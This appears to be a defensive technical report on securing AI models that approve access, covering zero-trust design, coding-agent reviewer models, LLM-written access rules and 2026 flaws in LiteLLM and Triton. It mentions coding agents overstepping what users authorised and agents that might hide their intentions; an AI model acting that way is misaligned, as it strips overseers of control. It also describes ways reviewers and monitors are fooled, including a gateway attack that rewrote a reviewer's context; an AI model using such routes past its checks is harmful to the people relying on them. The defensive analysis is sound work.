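# Securing AI systems that decide access: attacks on their code, models and infrastructure, and the defences

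## What an AI access decision system is and what it means to compromise one

An access decision system decides whether a person, device or program may use an organisation's resource at a given moment. The resource might be a payroll database, a cloud storage account or the command line of a server. Older systems use only written rules, such as a list of accounts and the files each may open. Some organisations now add an AI model, called the gatekeeper model, whose output affects whether the system grants access. The term access decision system (or guardian system) covers the model, the rules, the software around them, the machines and the cryptographic keys.

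A single AI access decision system usually controls access to many resources, so it is worth attacking in its own right. Whoever controls the system can grant or refuse access, or steal the keys it holds. How an attacker might gain control depends on how the system's parts are connected.

### The path of a request

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020, NIST Special Publication 800-207) describes networks where a request is not trusted merely because it comes from inside the building. It separates the decision point, which decides on a request, from the enforcement point, which carries out the decision. NIST's later practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, uses the same concepts.

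Suppose a payroll clerk opens an employee's record from a laptop. The request first reaches the enforcement point, perhaps a gateway in front of the database, which holds the connection and forwards the request to the decision point. A component of the decision point, which Rose and colleagues call the policy engine, collects the information it needs: the clerk's account and role, the laptop's software version and missing patches, reports of current attacks, the clerk's past behaviour, and the rules for this database. If the organisation uses a gatekeeper model, the engine passes it some of this information and gets back a score or a verdict. The engine then grants or refuses access and logs the decision.

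When the decision is to grant access, a second component, the policy administrator, generates a credential for the session and signals the enforcement point to open the path. In many systems that credential is an access token, a signed and usually time-limited statement that its holder may do something. Software that later receives the token checks its signature and expiry time but does not re-examine why access was granted.

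Access decisions work similarly for software agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands. The agent proposes a command, and the program hosting the agent holds it until a reviewer model allows or blocks it, then acts on the answer. That answer may be just an unsigned message between two pieces of software.

| Part | What it stores | Whom or what it relies on |
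|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Open sessions; the means of checking signatures | The decision point's answers |
| Rules | Who may reach what; thresholds and weightings | Administrators who can edit them |
| Gatekeeper model | Its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its instructions | Its developers, the machine that runs it, and the data fed to it |
| Token issuer | The signing key | The decision it receives |
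| Log | Past requests and decisions | Every component that writes to it |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a way for an attacker to compromise the system. Rose and colleagues want the decision and enforcement components to communicate over a logically separate network that ordinary machines can't reach, which would block some of these attacks. A separate network does little against an administrator with editing rights or a model that was altered before delivery.

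### Gatekeeper models in use

At a login, the gatekeeper usually estimates risk. Rose and colleagues contrast a criteria-based method, where every condition must hold, with a score-based one. The score-based method computes a confidence level from the value of each data source and a weight set by the organisation, then compares the result with a threshold for that resource. If the score is below the threshold, the system refuses access or reduces the user's rights, for example by letting them read a file but not change it. The system can also consider past behaviour. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100, it can raise an alert, even though each request would look proper on its own. Rose and colleagues do not specify whether a fixed formula or a trained model does the scoring.

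Screening classifiers sort content into acceptable and suspect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one that scans web pages, files and command output before they reach the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier adds a warning when a text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. This is a fairly weak gate because the agent still receives the text. In other designs, the classifier can refuse suspect content outright.

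A reviewer of a coding agent's actions has a more direct hold on access. Claude Code used to ask the programmer before running most commands. Auto mode, a research preview from March 2026 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), hands those approvals to a second model. (OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer, Auto-review.)

Auto mode applies fixed rules first. These immediately allow tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the reviewer. It first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that is instructed to lean towards blocking, then reasons in writing, more slowly, about whatever the filter flagged. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an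 action, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile text. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026. According to a 12 November check in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions by then started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default reviewer and warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

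### How often a sound gatekeeper errs

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show a trade-off between blocking harmless actions and letting through actions that should be stopped. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the full pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The quick filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, a rate few programmers would tolerate for long.

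Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so one more or one fewer miss would change the rate by about two percentage points. The pattern in the misses is probably more informative than the rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

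Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) based the case for that default on a different experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

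The 83% caught in March and the 89% caught in August aren't directly comparable because the cases were difficult in different ways. In the March cases, an agent trying to help had gone further than its user wanted, and the hard part was working out what the user had agreed to. The August commands were obviously dangerous, and the hard part, at least for a person, was continuing to pay attention. Employees had also refused some of the March actions at the time, so attentive people had already caught some of what the reviewer missed. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

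The human figure also needs some caution. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, so 13.6% may understate how careful people are with a production database. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, but the approval rate is not evidence that users read them closely.

In its strictest setting, *Parallax* (2026), a security design for AI agents, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A screening classifier accounted for 14 of these, each with complete confidence. Its developers had trained it to recognise hostile text, but Parallax used it to check file operations and emails. The default setting, which routes such actions around the classifier, blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions.

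Nobody had tampered with any of these models, so one wrongful approval in a log does not prove that someone has compromised the system. An attacker who has compromised it can also hide a few wrongful approvals among its ordinary mistakes.

### The reference monitor, and where a neural network strains it

A 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson, set out a standard for components that decide access, based on the idea of a reference monitor. The monitor must check every access, with no way round it, and must resist tampering. It must also be verifiable, which in practice means small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

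The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. These parts are called "trusted" because the policy depends on them, even if they are not trustworthy. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, counts the monitor, the host machine and the isolation layer around the agent as its trusted computing base. It also assumes that the company supplying the agent's model does not collude with the attacker. If any of these parts fails, or the company does collude, the design's guarantees no longer hold.

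A reference monitor can largely meet the first two requirements if it is placed carefully. A rule written into an agent's own instructions cannot serve as a reference monitor, because the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted data the rule is supposed to control. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) therefore puts the monitor outside the model, and adds that this is not enough if the monitor is itself a model reading text that the agent controls. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs as a separate process and is the only route between the agent and its tools. The case for calling it verifiable rests on its four layers of fixed rules, which engineers can test one at a time and which give the same answer every time.

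A reviewer cannot read and check a large neural network's policy in the same way, because the network's behaviour comes from learned numbers, often billions of them, and no identifiable part of them contains the policy. Testing can cover only a small sample of the possible inputs. A model may have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Such a model can pass every test that omits the trigger. Repeating a test may also give a different result. *Parallax* attributes its other four wrongful blocks to a language model whose verdicts varied from run to run.

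A deeper difficulty is that code can only be proved correct against a specification. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, proved that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, does what its specification requires. Nobody has a comparable specification for "the user authorised this", which is the question auto mode's reviewer gets wrong.

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the agent out of their trusted computing base but include two language-model classifiers in it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet characterised how well these classifiers resist attack in this role, and they call it a priority to rely on them less or to prove that the fixed rules are enough protection if the classifiers fail. They also ask whether the model that validates actions could be removed entirely. An organisation can still verify that the weights now running are exactly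 the ones it approved, which detects a swap but doesn't show whether the approved weights were sound.

### What compromise means

Rose and colleagues list "subversion of ZTA decision process" (ZTA is zero trust architecture) first among the threats to their design. The policy engine and policy administrator must approve every connection in such a network, so a human administrator who can edit the engine's rules can disrupt the whole organisation through unapproved changes or a mistake. A compromised policy administrator could give a device access to resources it should not reach. Rose and colleagues recommend configuring and monitoring both components properly, logging every configuration change, and making those changes subject to audit.

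That advice is sensible for rules but fits a gatekeeper model less well. An auditor can read a change to a threshold, but when a model's weights change, the auditor will find, at best, a record that somebody replaced one enormous file with another. The 2020 publication discusses AI mainly as software agents that help to administer the network, and it recommends regular retuning to address their wrong decisions. It also distinguishes an attacker who tricks such an agent from one who steals the agent's credentials and impersonates it.

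An attacker compromises a system by changing one of its parts, or by gaining control of a part or a secret that should belong only to the owner. Deceiving a sound model with a misleading input is not compromise, because it leaves the system as its owner installed it.

Compromise can have four results, and one break-in may produce several of them. The most obvious is a wrongful grant, in which the system admits someone whom the policy excludes. An attacker can cause this by altering a rule, the model, or the message that carries the decision to the enforcement point, and the three look alike from outside.

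Wrongful refusals get less attention, though they can stop an organisation working. Rose and colleagues note that an attacker might cut off everyone, one branch office or a single remote employee, and that a hosting company can do the same by accident. They suggest running the enforcement components in several places, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Claude Code denies an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict. Engineers call this failing closed, and it means that an attacker who can stop the server from responding can also halt the work.

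Attackers can keep using stolen secrets after they lose access to the system. With a copy of the signing key, an attacker can create valid tokens without sending the decision point a request, so the decision log has no entry for them. AI gateways attract attackers for a similar reason, since these servers sit between applications and models and store provider keys. Even the access rules are worth stealing, because they show which accounts can reach the most valuable data. Rose and colleagues recommend protecting such material with the strictest access policies and allowing only designated administrator accounts to reach it.

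Falsified records can hide the other three. They can also cause new wrongful grants, because a gatekeeper that weighs past behaviour is more likely to accept an unusual request if someone has rewritten the history to make it look routine. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* links each log entry to the previous one by a cryptographic fingerprint, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. However, a compromised decision point can still write a false entry, which the chain will then preserve.

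## How much authority the model should have

The damage a compromised gatekeeper model can do depends on how much authority its answer has. An organisation decides this when it designs the system, and has roughly four options.

The model can decide alone, and the enforcement point carries out its decision. In a "rules AND model" design, a request must pass both a set of fixed rules and the model, so the model can refuse what the rules allow but can't allow what they refuse. In an exceptions design, the rules decide ordinary requests and the model can grant a limited set of extra ones. Finally, the model can write the rules in advance, and ordinary software applies them to each request without using the model.

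### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100 users and 100 resources, which makes 10,000 possible user-resource pairs. Its rules allow 400 of them. The company has marked 500 more as eligible for exceptions, for instance so that an engineer can read another team's server logs during an outage. It should never allow the other 9,100.

Let R be the set of the 400 pairs, E the set of the 500 pairs, and M the set of pairs that the model approves. An attacker who alters only the model controls M.

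| Design | Pairs open | If the model approves everything | If the model refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | M | 10,000 | 0 |
| Rules AND model | Pairs in both R and M | 400 | 0 |
| Exceptions | R, plus pairs in both E and M | 900 | 400 |
| Model writes rules in advance | Whatever the installed rules allow | No change until someone installs new rules | No change until someone installs new rules |

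When both the rules and the model must approve access, an attacker who controls the model can't open any pair that the rules exclude. But the company loses the refusals that a sound model would have added, such as blocking a payroll clerk's account when someone uses it from a stolen laptop. The attacker can also make the model refuse everyone, which closes all 400 pairs and stops the company working. The exceptions design puts 500 more pairs at risk, but it keeps the 400 ordinary pairs open even if the model refuses everything, which a hospital might reasonably prefer.

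These limits hold only while the attacker can't tamper with the rules or the enforcement point. If the machine that runs the model also stores the rules, one break-in may let the attacker change both the model and the rules. The counts also treat all pairs alike, but a single pair might be an administrator's access to the rules, and that pair should never be among the 500. Users would soon notice if an attacker approved everything, so a careful attacker might approve just one extra account, which is often enough.

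If the attacker alters a rule-writing model before it writes, the new rules could open as many as all 10,000 pairs. But because rules are text, the company can test them before installing them, by running them over every pair and comparing the result with the 400 currently open. If the new rules open 430, someone can review the 30 extra pairs. Real rules often also depend on the time or the device, which adds cases to test but doesn't change the method.

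### Codex and its reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses an exceptions design. The operating system runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, which by default lets them write only inside the project folder and blocks network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second model that approves or denies only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for example to run a command with wider permissions, make a network connection that the sandbox blocks, edit a file elsewhere on the machine, or open a new website. Commands that can run within the sandbox go ahead without review.

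Turning on Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox. It only changes who answers requests that would otherwise go to the user. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact action proposed. (Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, doesn't see tool output.)

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

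Judging by these numbers, a corrupted reviewer would be hard to spot. If someone had altered it to approve everything, its approval rate would have risen from 99% to 100%, and seven more actions would have run. The serious damage would come later, when the attacker got the agent to request something harmful.

In the worked example, the company had listed its 500 possible exceptions, but the limit on what Codex's reviewer could let through is less definite. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer's policy denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation and no deny rule matches. But the policy is text that the reviewer model reads and applies, so an altered model could ignore it.

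Firmer limits have to come from outside the reviewer. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the fixed rules the company adds for its own staff. These rules allow common harmless commands and can block specific dangerous ones. They also block some internet destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can also set requirements that users can't override, including one that keeps Codex inside its sandbox.

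According to OpenAI, Codex blocks an action if the review fails, whether in building the reviewer's prompt, running the review session or reading the reviewer's answer. Codex also blocks the action if the review times out, but it reports this separately, with a message to the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Stalling the reviewer therefore stops only work that crosses the sandbox boundary, while edits and tests inside the sandbox continue.

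A reviewer altered to refuse everything would cause more trouble. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse it again. So the user would have to switch approvals back to a person, which is Codex's default setting.

The sandbox also permits some harmful actions that the reviewer never sees. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of a code-formatting tool installed in the project folder. The agent can alter that tool without approval, and if the user's editor runs it on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. Commands in the sandbox can also read most of the user's files, including any that contain keys. While the network is off, a command can't send those keys out directly, but a compromised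 reviewer could approve the connection it needs.

### The case for a model's judgement

OpenAI built the reviewer partly because people were getting round the fixed rules. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who tired of approval prompts switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Others wrote fixed rules that were easy to read but so broad that they protected very little. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" outside the sandbox, and a Python command can do almost anything the user can. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

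Asking a person to approve every command doesn't solve this. Trębacz and colleagues mention users who approve commands they don't understand, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

A model can also account for circumstances that the rules' author didn't foresee. Deleting a folder is fine if the user has just asked for it but can be disastrous if the agent has misread the request, and a rule based only on the command can't distinguish the two cases. Auto-review takes the user's request into account, so it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

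The reviewer makes mistakes. On synthetic cases where an agent had gone too far, it denied 90.3% of the actions. It denied 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile text planted in the agent's reading, across three kinds of attack. That figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the extra misses were not serious. Testers at OpenAI also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to give firm guarantees, and they warn that it won't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

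### Letting the model decide alone

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on smartphone permissions. First, 307 people in the US and UK described their privacy preferences in a few sentences. They then made 14,682 decisions in total about whether 14 well-known apps should get access to their camera, contacts, location and so on. Six models answered the same questions, at first without seeing anyone's preferences.

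Each model matched the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the tasks. All six models allowed access when the user's own request required it, such as camera access to take a picture. Some did worse on six requests that the researchers thought any careful user should refuse. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, fewer than the four that most participants refused. A plausible excuse sometimes led a model to allow access, for example that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers location-based services. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the differences between designs matter more here than the individual scores.

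Giving GPT-4o each person's stated preferences raised its average agreement with their decisions from 66.5% to only 70.4%. Agreement reached 100% for some people but was 22% for one. People don't always follow their stated preferences, and some who wrote permissive statements refused many requests.

A participant's first answer isn't always the right one, either. Groschupp and colleagues went back to participants with 611 cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them about whether to allow access, and in 49% of these the participant switched to the model's answer. Participants were much more likely to switch when the model had been stricter than they were. But they had just read the model's explanation, so some of them may simply have found it persuasive.

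A designer can let the model decide only when it is confident enough and send all other requests to the user. Groschupp and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, measuring its confidence by the probability it gave to its answer. The model could allow a request only at 100% confidence and refuse one only at 50% or more. It settled 64.3% of the requests by itself and never allowed anything the user had refused, but about 30% of its decisions refused something the user had allowed. The researchers compared thresholds and counted errors on the same data, so with new users the model may allow some requests they would refuse.

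This method also depends on the model being sound. Because the model produces the confidence score, an attacker who alters the model can make it give a wrongful approval the highest score. The score can be useless even without an attacker. GPT-4.1's confidence, for example, bore no relation to how much participants agreed with each other. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that no app would try to trick the model, and they did not study a compromised model.

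*LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) reports much higher accuracy, but on a much easier problem. The system controls access to student homework under seven written policies. For instance, only the author may submit a piece of homework, and nobody may grade it until it has two reviews. A program generated 10,000 example requests and worked out the correct answer to each from those policies. Zisad and Hasan trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on a tenth of the data, and it reached 98.5% accuracy. A conventional system based on the attributes of users and resources reached 58.5%, one based on owners' permissions 27.5%, and one based on users' roles 14.5%.

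A fixed program produced the correct answers, and so had already scored 100%, which means this result doesn't show that models beat rules. The comparison systems also seem badly set up. All three scored zero on grading requests, which are yes-or-no questions, so reversing their answers would have made every one correct. The number of reviews is just another attribute of the homework, and an ordinary rule can check it.

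The trained model still got 7.9% of requests to replace homework wrong, even though the policy for those requests fits in one sentence. Zisad and Hasan acknowledge that the model is slower than a rule engine and leave attacks on it to future work. An organisation that can write a program to label the training data could probably use that program to make the decisions.

### Letting the model write the rules

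A model that only writes access rules doesn't handle live requests, but an error in a rule can stay in force for months. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked Claude to turn 372 English statements into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine. With a single direct prompt, Claude produced rules for only 77 of the statements, and 57 of those (15.3% of the 372) passed all the automatic checks.

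Eight of the 77 statements were prohibitions, and Claude got five of them wrong, the 62.5% error rate that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy emphasise. It typically wrote a rule file that refuses access by default but contains no active prohibition. Such a file can look safe when an engineer tests it alone, but the default refusal no longer applies if another rule grants access. For example, if the statement is "nurses may not change prescriptions" and another rule lets all clinical staff change them, nurses can change them too.

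Some errors opened access more directly. In three of five policies about people's own records, Claude left out the ownership check. A policy meant to let patients read their own records could then let them read other patients' records too. The rule engine accepts such a file because its syntax is valid.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's remedy is to break the work into steps:

1. The system splits the text into single policies and extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose of each.
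2. It checks these parts against the organisation's own list of valid terms, and the model may use only those terms when it writes the rule.
3. Ordinary software compiles the rule and checks its style, then returns any errors to the model for up to three rounds of correction.
4. Further fixed checks compare the rule with the original English. If the English has a phrase like "their own records", the rule must contain an ownership condition.
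5. The system generates and runs tests of requests that the rule should allow and requests that it should refuse.

This raised the share of correct policies from 15.3% to 50.3%, mostly because the pipeline attempted more statements. On the 77 statements that both methods handled, the pass rate rose from 74.0% to 90.9%. The pipeline got all five ownership policies and seven of the eight prohibitions right. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy claim in one passage that these failures fell to zero, but their results still show one prohibition wrong. With only eight cases, neither the 62.5% nor the improvement is a reliable guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

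The tests can also miss errors in the rules. The system builds each rule and its tests from the same extracted parts, so a condition missed during extraction may be absent from both. It also adjusts the test requests that should succeed until they satisfy whatever conditions the rule contains. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing the tests does not prove that a rule means the same as the original English, and they plan to separate test writing from rule writing.

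The check on phrases like "their own" is probably the design's best protection against a compromised model. It runs outside the model and starts from the original text, so it could catch a model altered to leave out the ownership condition. It covers only the kinds of omission its developers thought of, so a person still has to check for others.

### Which requests suit which design

Fixed rules are useful however accurate models become, because people can work out what the rules allow and because the rules make the trusted computing base smaller. When the model decides alone, a failure in its weights, in the software that runs it or in an update to either could open any of the 10,000 pairs. With rules AND model, such a failure can't open a pair outside the 400 that the rules allow, although the organisation still depends on those parts to make the extra refusals and to grant any access at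 all.

Verification doesn't help if the rules are bad, as OpenAI found with the users who allowed every Python command. So the choice depends mostly on whether the organisation can state in advance who should have access. If it can, there is little reason to give the model the power to grant access.

Payroll records, signing keys and administrator accounts suit "rules AND model", where both must approve access. Few people need these resources, and a wrongful grant could do serious damage. The model can still block someone the rules allow if that person behaves strangely. Because a faulty or altered model could lock everyone out, a few named people need a way in that bypasses it.

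Coding agents and staff dealing with an outage make too many unpredictable requests to list in full, so an exceptions design suits them better. The exceptions shouldn't include irreversible actions or access to the rules, the reviewer or the logs. For authorised security testing, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends checking each sensitive action against the written scope of the job and sending it to a separate reviewer. Ambiguous or high-risk actions go to a person. Independent limits on files, networks and identities stay in place throughout, and the system refuses the action if the reviewer is unavailable. Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's API have to add all this themselves, because Auto-review comes only with Codex.

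Model-written rules suit policies that already exist in writing and seldom change, such as a hospital's policy on who may see prescriptions, because someone has time to read and test the rules before they take effect. Model-written rules are a poor fit for emergencies, when the system has to decide whether a specific doctor needs a specific file.

Letting the model decide alone is reasonable mainly when one person owns the data and bears the consequences, as with permissions on a phone. Even then, it is safer to let the model refuse requests on its own but send doubtful approvals to the owner, because withdrawing a permission later doesn't delete the contacts an app has already copied.

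## Vulnerabilities in gateways and inference servers

Fixed rules can limit the access an altered gatekeeper model can grant, but an attacker usually gains more by taking over the server software around the model. An attacker who runs code inside that software can read the requests, change the answers and use the credentials it often holds for other services. Breaking in rarely requires knowledge of machine learning, because most of the flaws are ordinary mistakes in web software.

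This applies both to AI gateways and to inference servers, which load a model and run requests through it. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway maintained by the company BerriAI, is a useful case because researchers published many of its flaws in 2026. Applications use it as a single interface to models from more than 100 providers. It checks who may use which model, and it can run guardrails, which are extra checks on requests and answers. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports 97 million downloads a month and warns that other AI products include LiteLLM, so some organisations run it without knowing.

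### What an attacker gains from a gateway

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let anyone with a default low-privilege account run code on the server. A setting meant to limit what an access key could reach could also expand it. Users could make themselves administrators by editing the role in their own account record. LiteLLM also ran Python guardrails without properly isolating them from the rest of the server. Version 1.83.14 was the first to fix all three flaws.

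Such a takeover exposes the gateway's master key, its database password and every provider key it stores. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the server also holds the decryption key. The attacker can read all prompts and answers too, which, according to The Hacker News (2026), often contain source code, internal support tickets and pasted secrets.

Obsidian's researchers also demonstrated an attack on a developer running Claude Code in auto mode through a compromised LiteLLM gateway. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a command the attacker had chosen. Claude Code then sent the command to its reviewer model for a safety check, but that request went through the same gateway, which rewrote the context so that the command appeared to be allowed. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the attacker control of the developer's machine.

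Nobody had altered either model, and a more accurate reviewer might not have helped, because it would have judged the same rewritten text. Sending the reviewer's questions by a separate route would probably help, because the attacker would then have to compromise that route too, or get the command past a reviewer that could see the true context. Obsidian presented this as a demonstration and had not seen anyone use it in an attack.

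### Four flaws in LiteLLM

Security researchers give each published flaw a CVE number. These four LiteLLM flaws from 2026 come from four different types of mistake.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could get | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CVE-2026-42208) | A network connection to the gateway, but no account | Contents of the database | 1.83.7 |
| Host-header bypass (CVE-2026-48710) | A network connection and a free choice of Host header, but no account | Protected management functions | 1.84.0 |
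| Escalation (CVE-2026-35029) | Any valid key | The gateway's configuration, and through it the server | 1.83.0 |
| Redirection (CVE-2026-59823) | An account on the gateway | Provider keys | 1.83.9 |

LiteLLM looks up each caller's key in a database, using a query written in the language SQL. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), versions from 1.81.16 onwards put the caller's key directly into the text of the query. A caller could therefore send a piece of SQL in place of a key, and the database would treat it as part of the command. The standard remedy is to pass the key separately, so that the database handles it only as data. Because the mistake was in the code that checks keys, an attacker didn't need a valid one. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, add that the harm depends on the gateway's configuration, its exposure to the network, the database's permissions and what the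 organisation keeps there. (They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer.)

The Host-header flaw arose because two parts of the same server determined the requested path differently. A web request includes a Host header, which names the site the client wants. Starlette, a Python web library that LiteLLM uses, rebuilt the request's address partly from this header. LiteLLM's access check used the rebuilt address, while the code that chose what to serve used the path in the original request. A malformed header could therefore make the check treat a request for a management function as one for a public page and let it through. This broke the requirement that a reference monitor check the same request that the system will carry out.

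CVE-2026-48710 refers only to the Starlette flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* lists as fixed in Starlette 1.0.1. LiteLLM's own flaw is CVE-2026-49468. LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* gives three conditions for an attack: the organisation runs the gateway server and not just LiteLLM's programming library, the version is older than 1.84.0, and untrusted clients can reach the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) records that most installations are safe, since any server in front that validates the header will block the attack. LiteLLM is more cautious because some front servers pass the header on unchanged, and it recommends filtering only as a stopgap until the organisation upgrades. LiteLLM's developers also searched for other code that worked out the path in the same way, and corrected it in later releases, including 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2.

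The escalation flaw was in LiteLLM's function for changing its configuration, which checked that the caller had a valid key but not that they were an administrator. An earlier *Security Update* by Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) says this could let any user read files on the server, take over an administrator's account or run code. It also describes an optional login method that identified returning users by the first 20 characters of their access tokens. Tokens signed with the same algorithm begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token and take over another user's session. Few organisations were at risk because this method is off by default.

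LiteLLM attaches the organisation's key to each request it sends to a provider, so a user who can redirect a request to their own server can obtain the key. Check Point, the security company that reported one such flaw, CVE-2026-59823, told users to install version 1.83.9 or later. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* describes another, which any logged-in user could exploit. LiteLLM checked for settings that might change the destination but missed some, including copies nested inside other fields. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fix that flaw, so an organisation that stopped upgrading at 1.83.9 could still lose its provider keys.

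### Credentials in the logs

In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that its logs could expose API keys without a break-in. LiteLLM records the result of each guardrail for administrators to inspect. An organisation's custom guardrail might return the whole request instead of only a verdict. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the logging code stored this result without removing the request's headers, which could include the keys in readable form.

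The keys could then appear in the gateway's spending logs, which some administrators can open, and in telemetry, the performance records that engineers use to trace faults. Keys were exposed only if a guardrail returned the full data, the gateway logged it through the standard path, and someone had access to the resulting records. The flaw didn't let outsiders log in or change a model's answers. But people who can read telemetry often have no right to use the keys it might contain, and copies may remain there long after the gateway is upgraded. LiteLLM fixed the code in version 1.82.3 and told affected organisations to replace any credentials that might have reached the logs. It listed the duration of the incident as unknown.

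LiteLLM used to mask only the first five characters of each key and log the rest, according to Intruder. Version 1.44.12 fixed this flaw.

### Taking over an inference server

An inference server usually holds fewer passwords than a gateway, but it produces the gatekeeper's answer. Someone who controls the server can turn "block" into "allow" without changing the model's weights.

Triton, Nvidia's inference server, can run models from many machine-learning frameworks. It passes some requests to a separate process for Python models, and the two processes exchange data through a region of shared memory with a private name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how a remote attacker with no account could use a series of small flaws there:

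1. An unusually large request caused an error, and the error message gave away the private name of the memory region.
2. Triton also lets clients use shared memory to speed up large transfers. It didn't check whether the name a client supplied belonged to the client or to Triton itself, so the attacker could supply the private name.
3. The attacker could then read and write the memory that controlled communication between the two processes, which opened several ways to run code on the server.

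Wiz, a cloud security company, withheld the details of the last step but warned that an attacker could steal models, read the data they process, alter their answers or move on to other machines. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07, released in August 2025. The leaked name would have been almost harmless if Triton had checked who owned the memory region.

### Unsafe deserialisation

Programs often send each other structured data, such as a batch of requests waiting for a model. The sender turns the data into a string of bytes (serialising), and the receiver rebuilds the data from those bytes (deserialising). Some formats contain only data, but Python's pickle format also contains instructions for rebuilding the original object. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, explains that Python executes these instructions as it reads the data. Anyone who can send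 a pickle message to a program that opens it can therefore run code in that program.

Inference servers often split their work across several processes and machines, so their developers favour fast internal messaging. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle messages over ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without authenticating the sender. They then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

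The developers chose different remedies. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data, and Modular switched to msgpack, a compact format. The vLLM project made a newer engine, without the flaw, its default. Nvidia required each message to include a code computed from a shared secret, so that the receiver could reject messages from anyone who lacked the secret. Changing the format removes more of the danger than Nvidia's remedy, because an attacker who steals the secret or takes over another internal process may still be able to send a harmful message.

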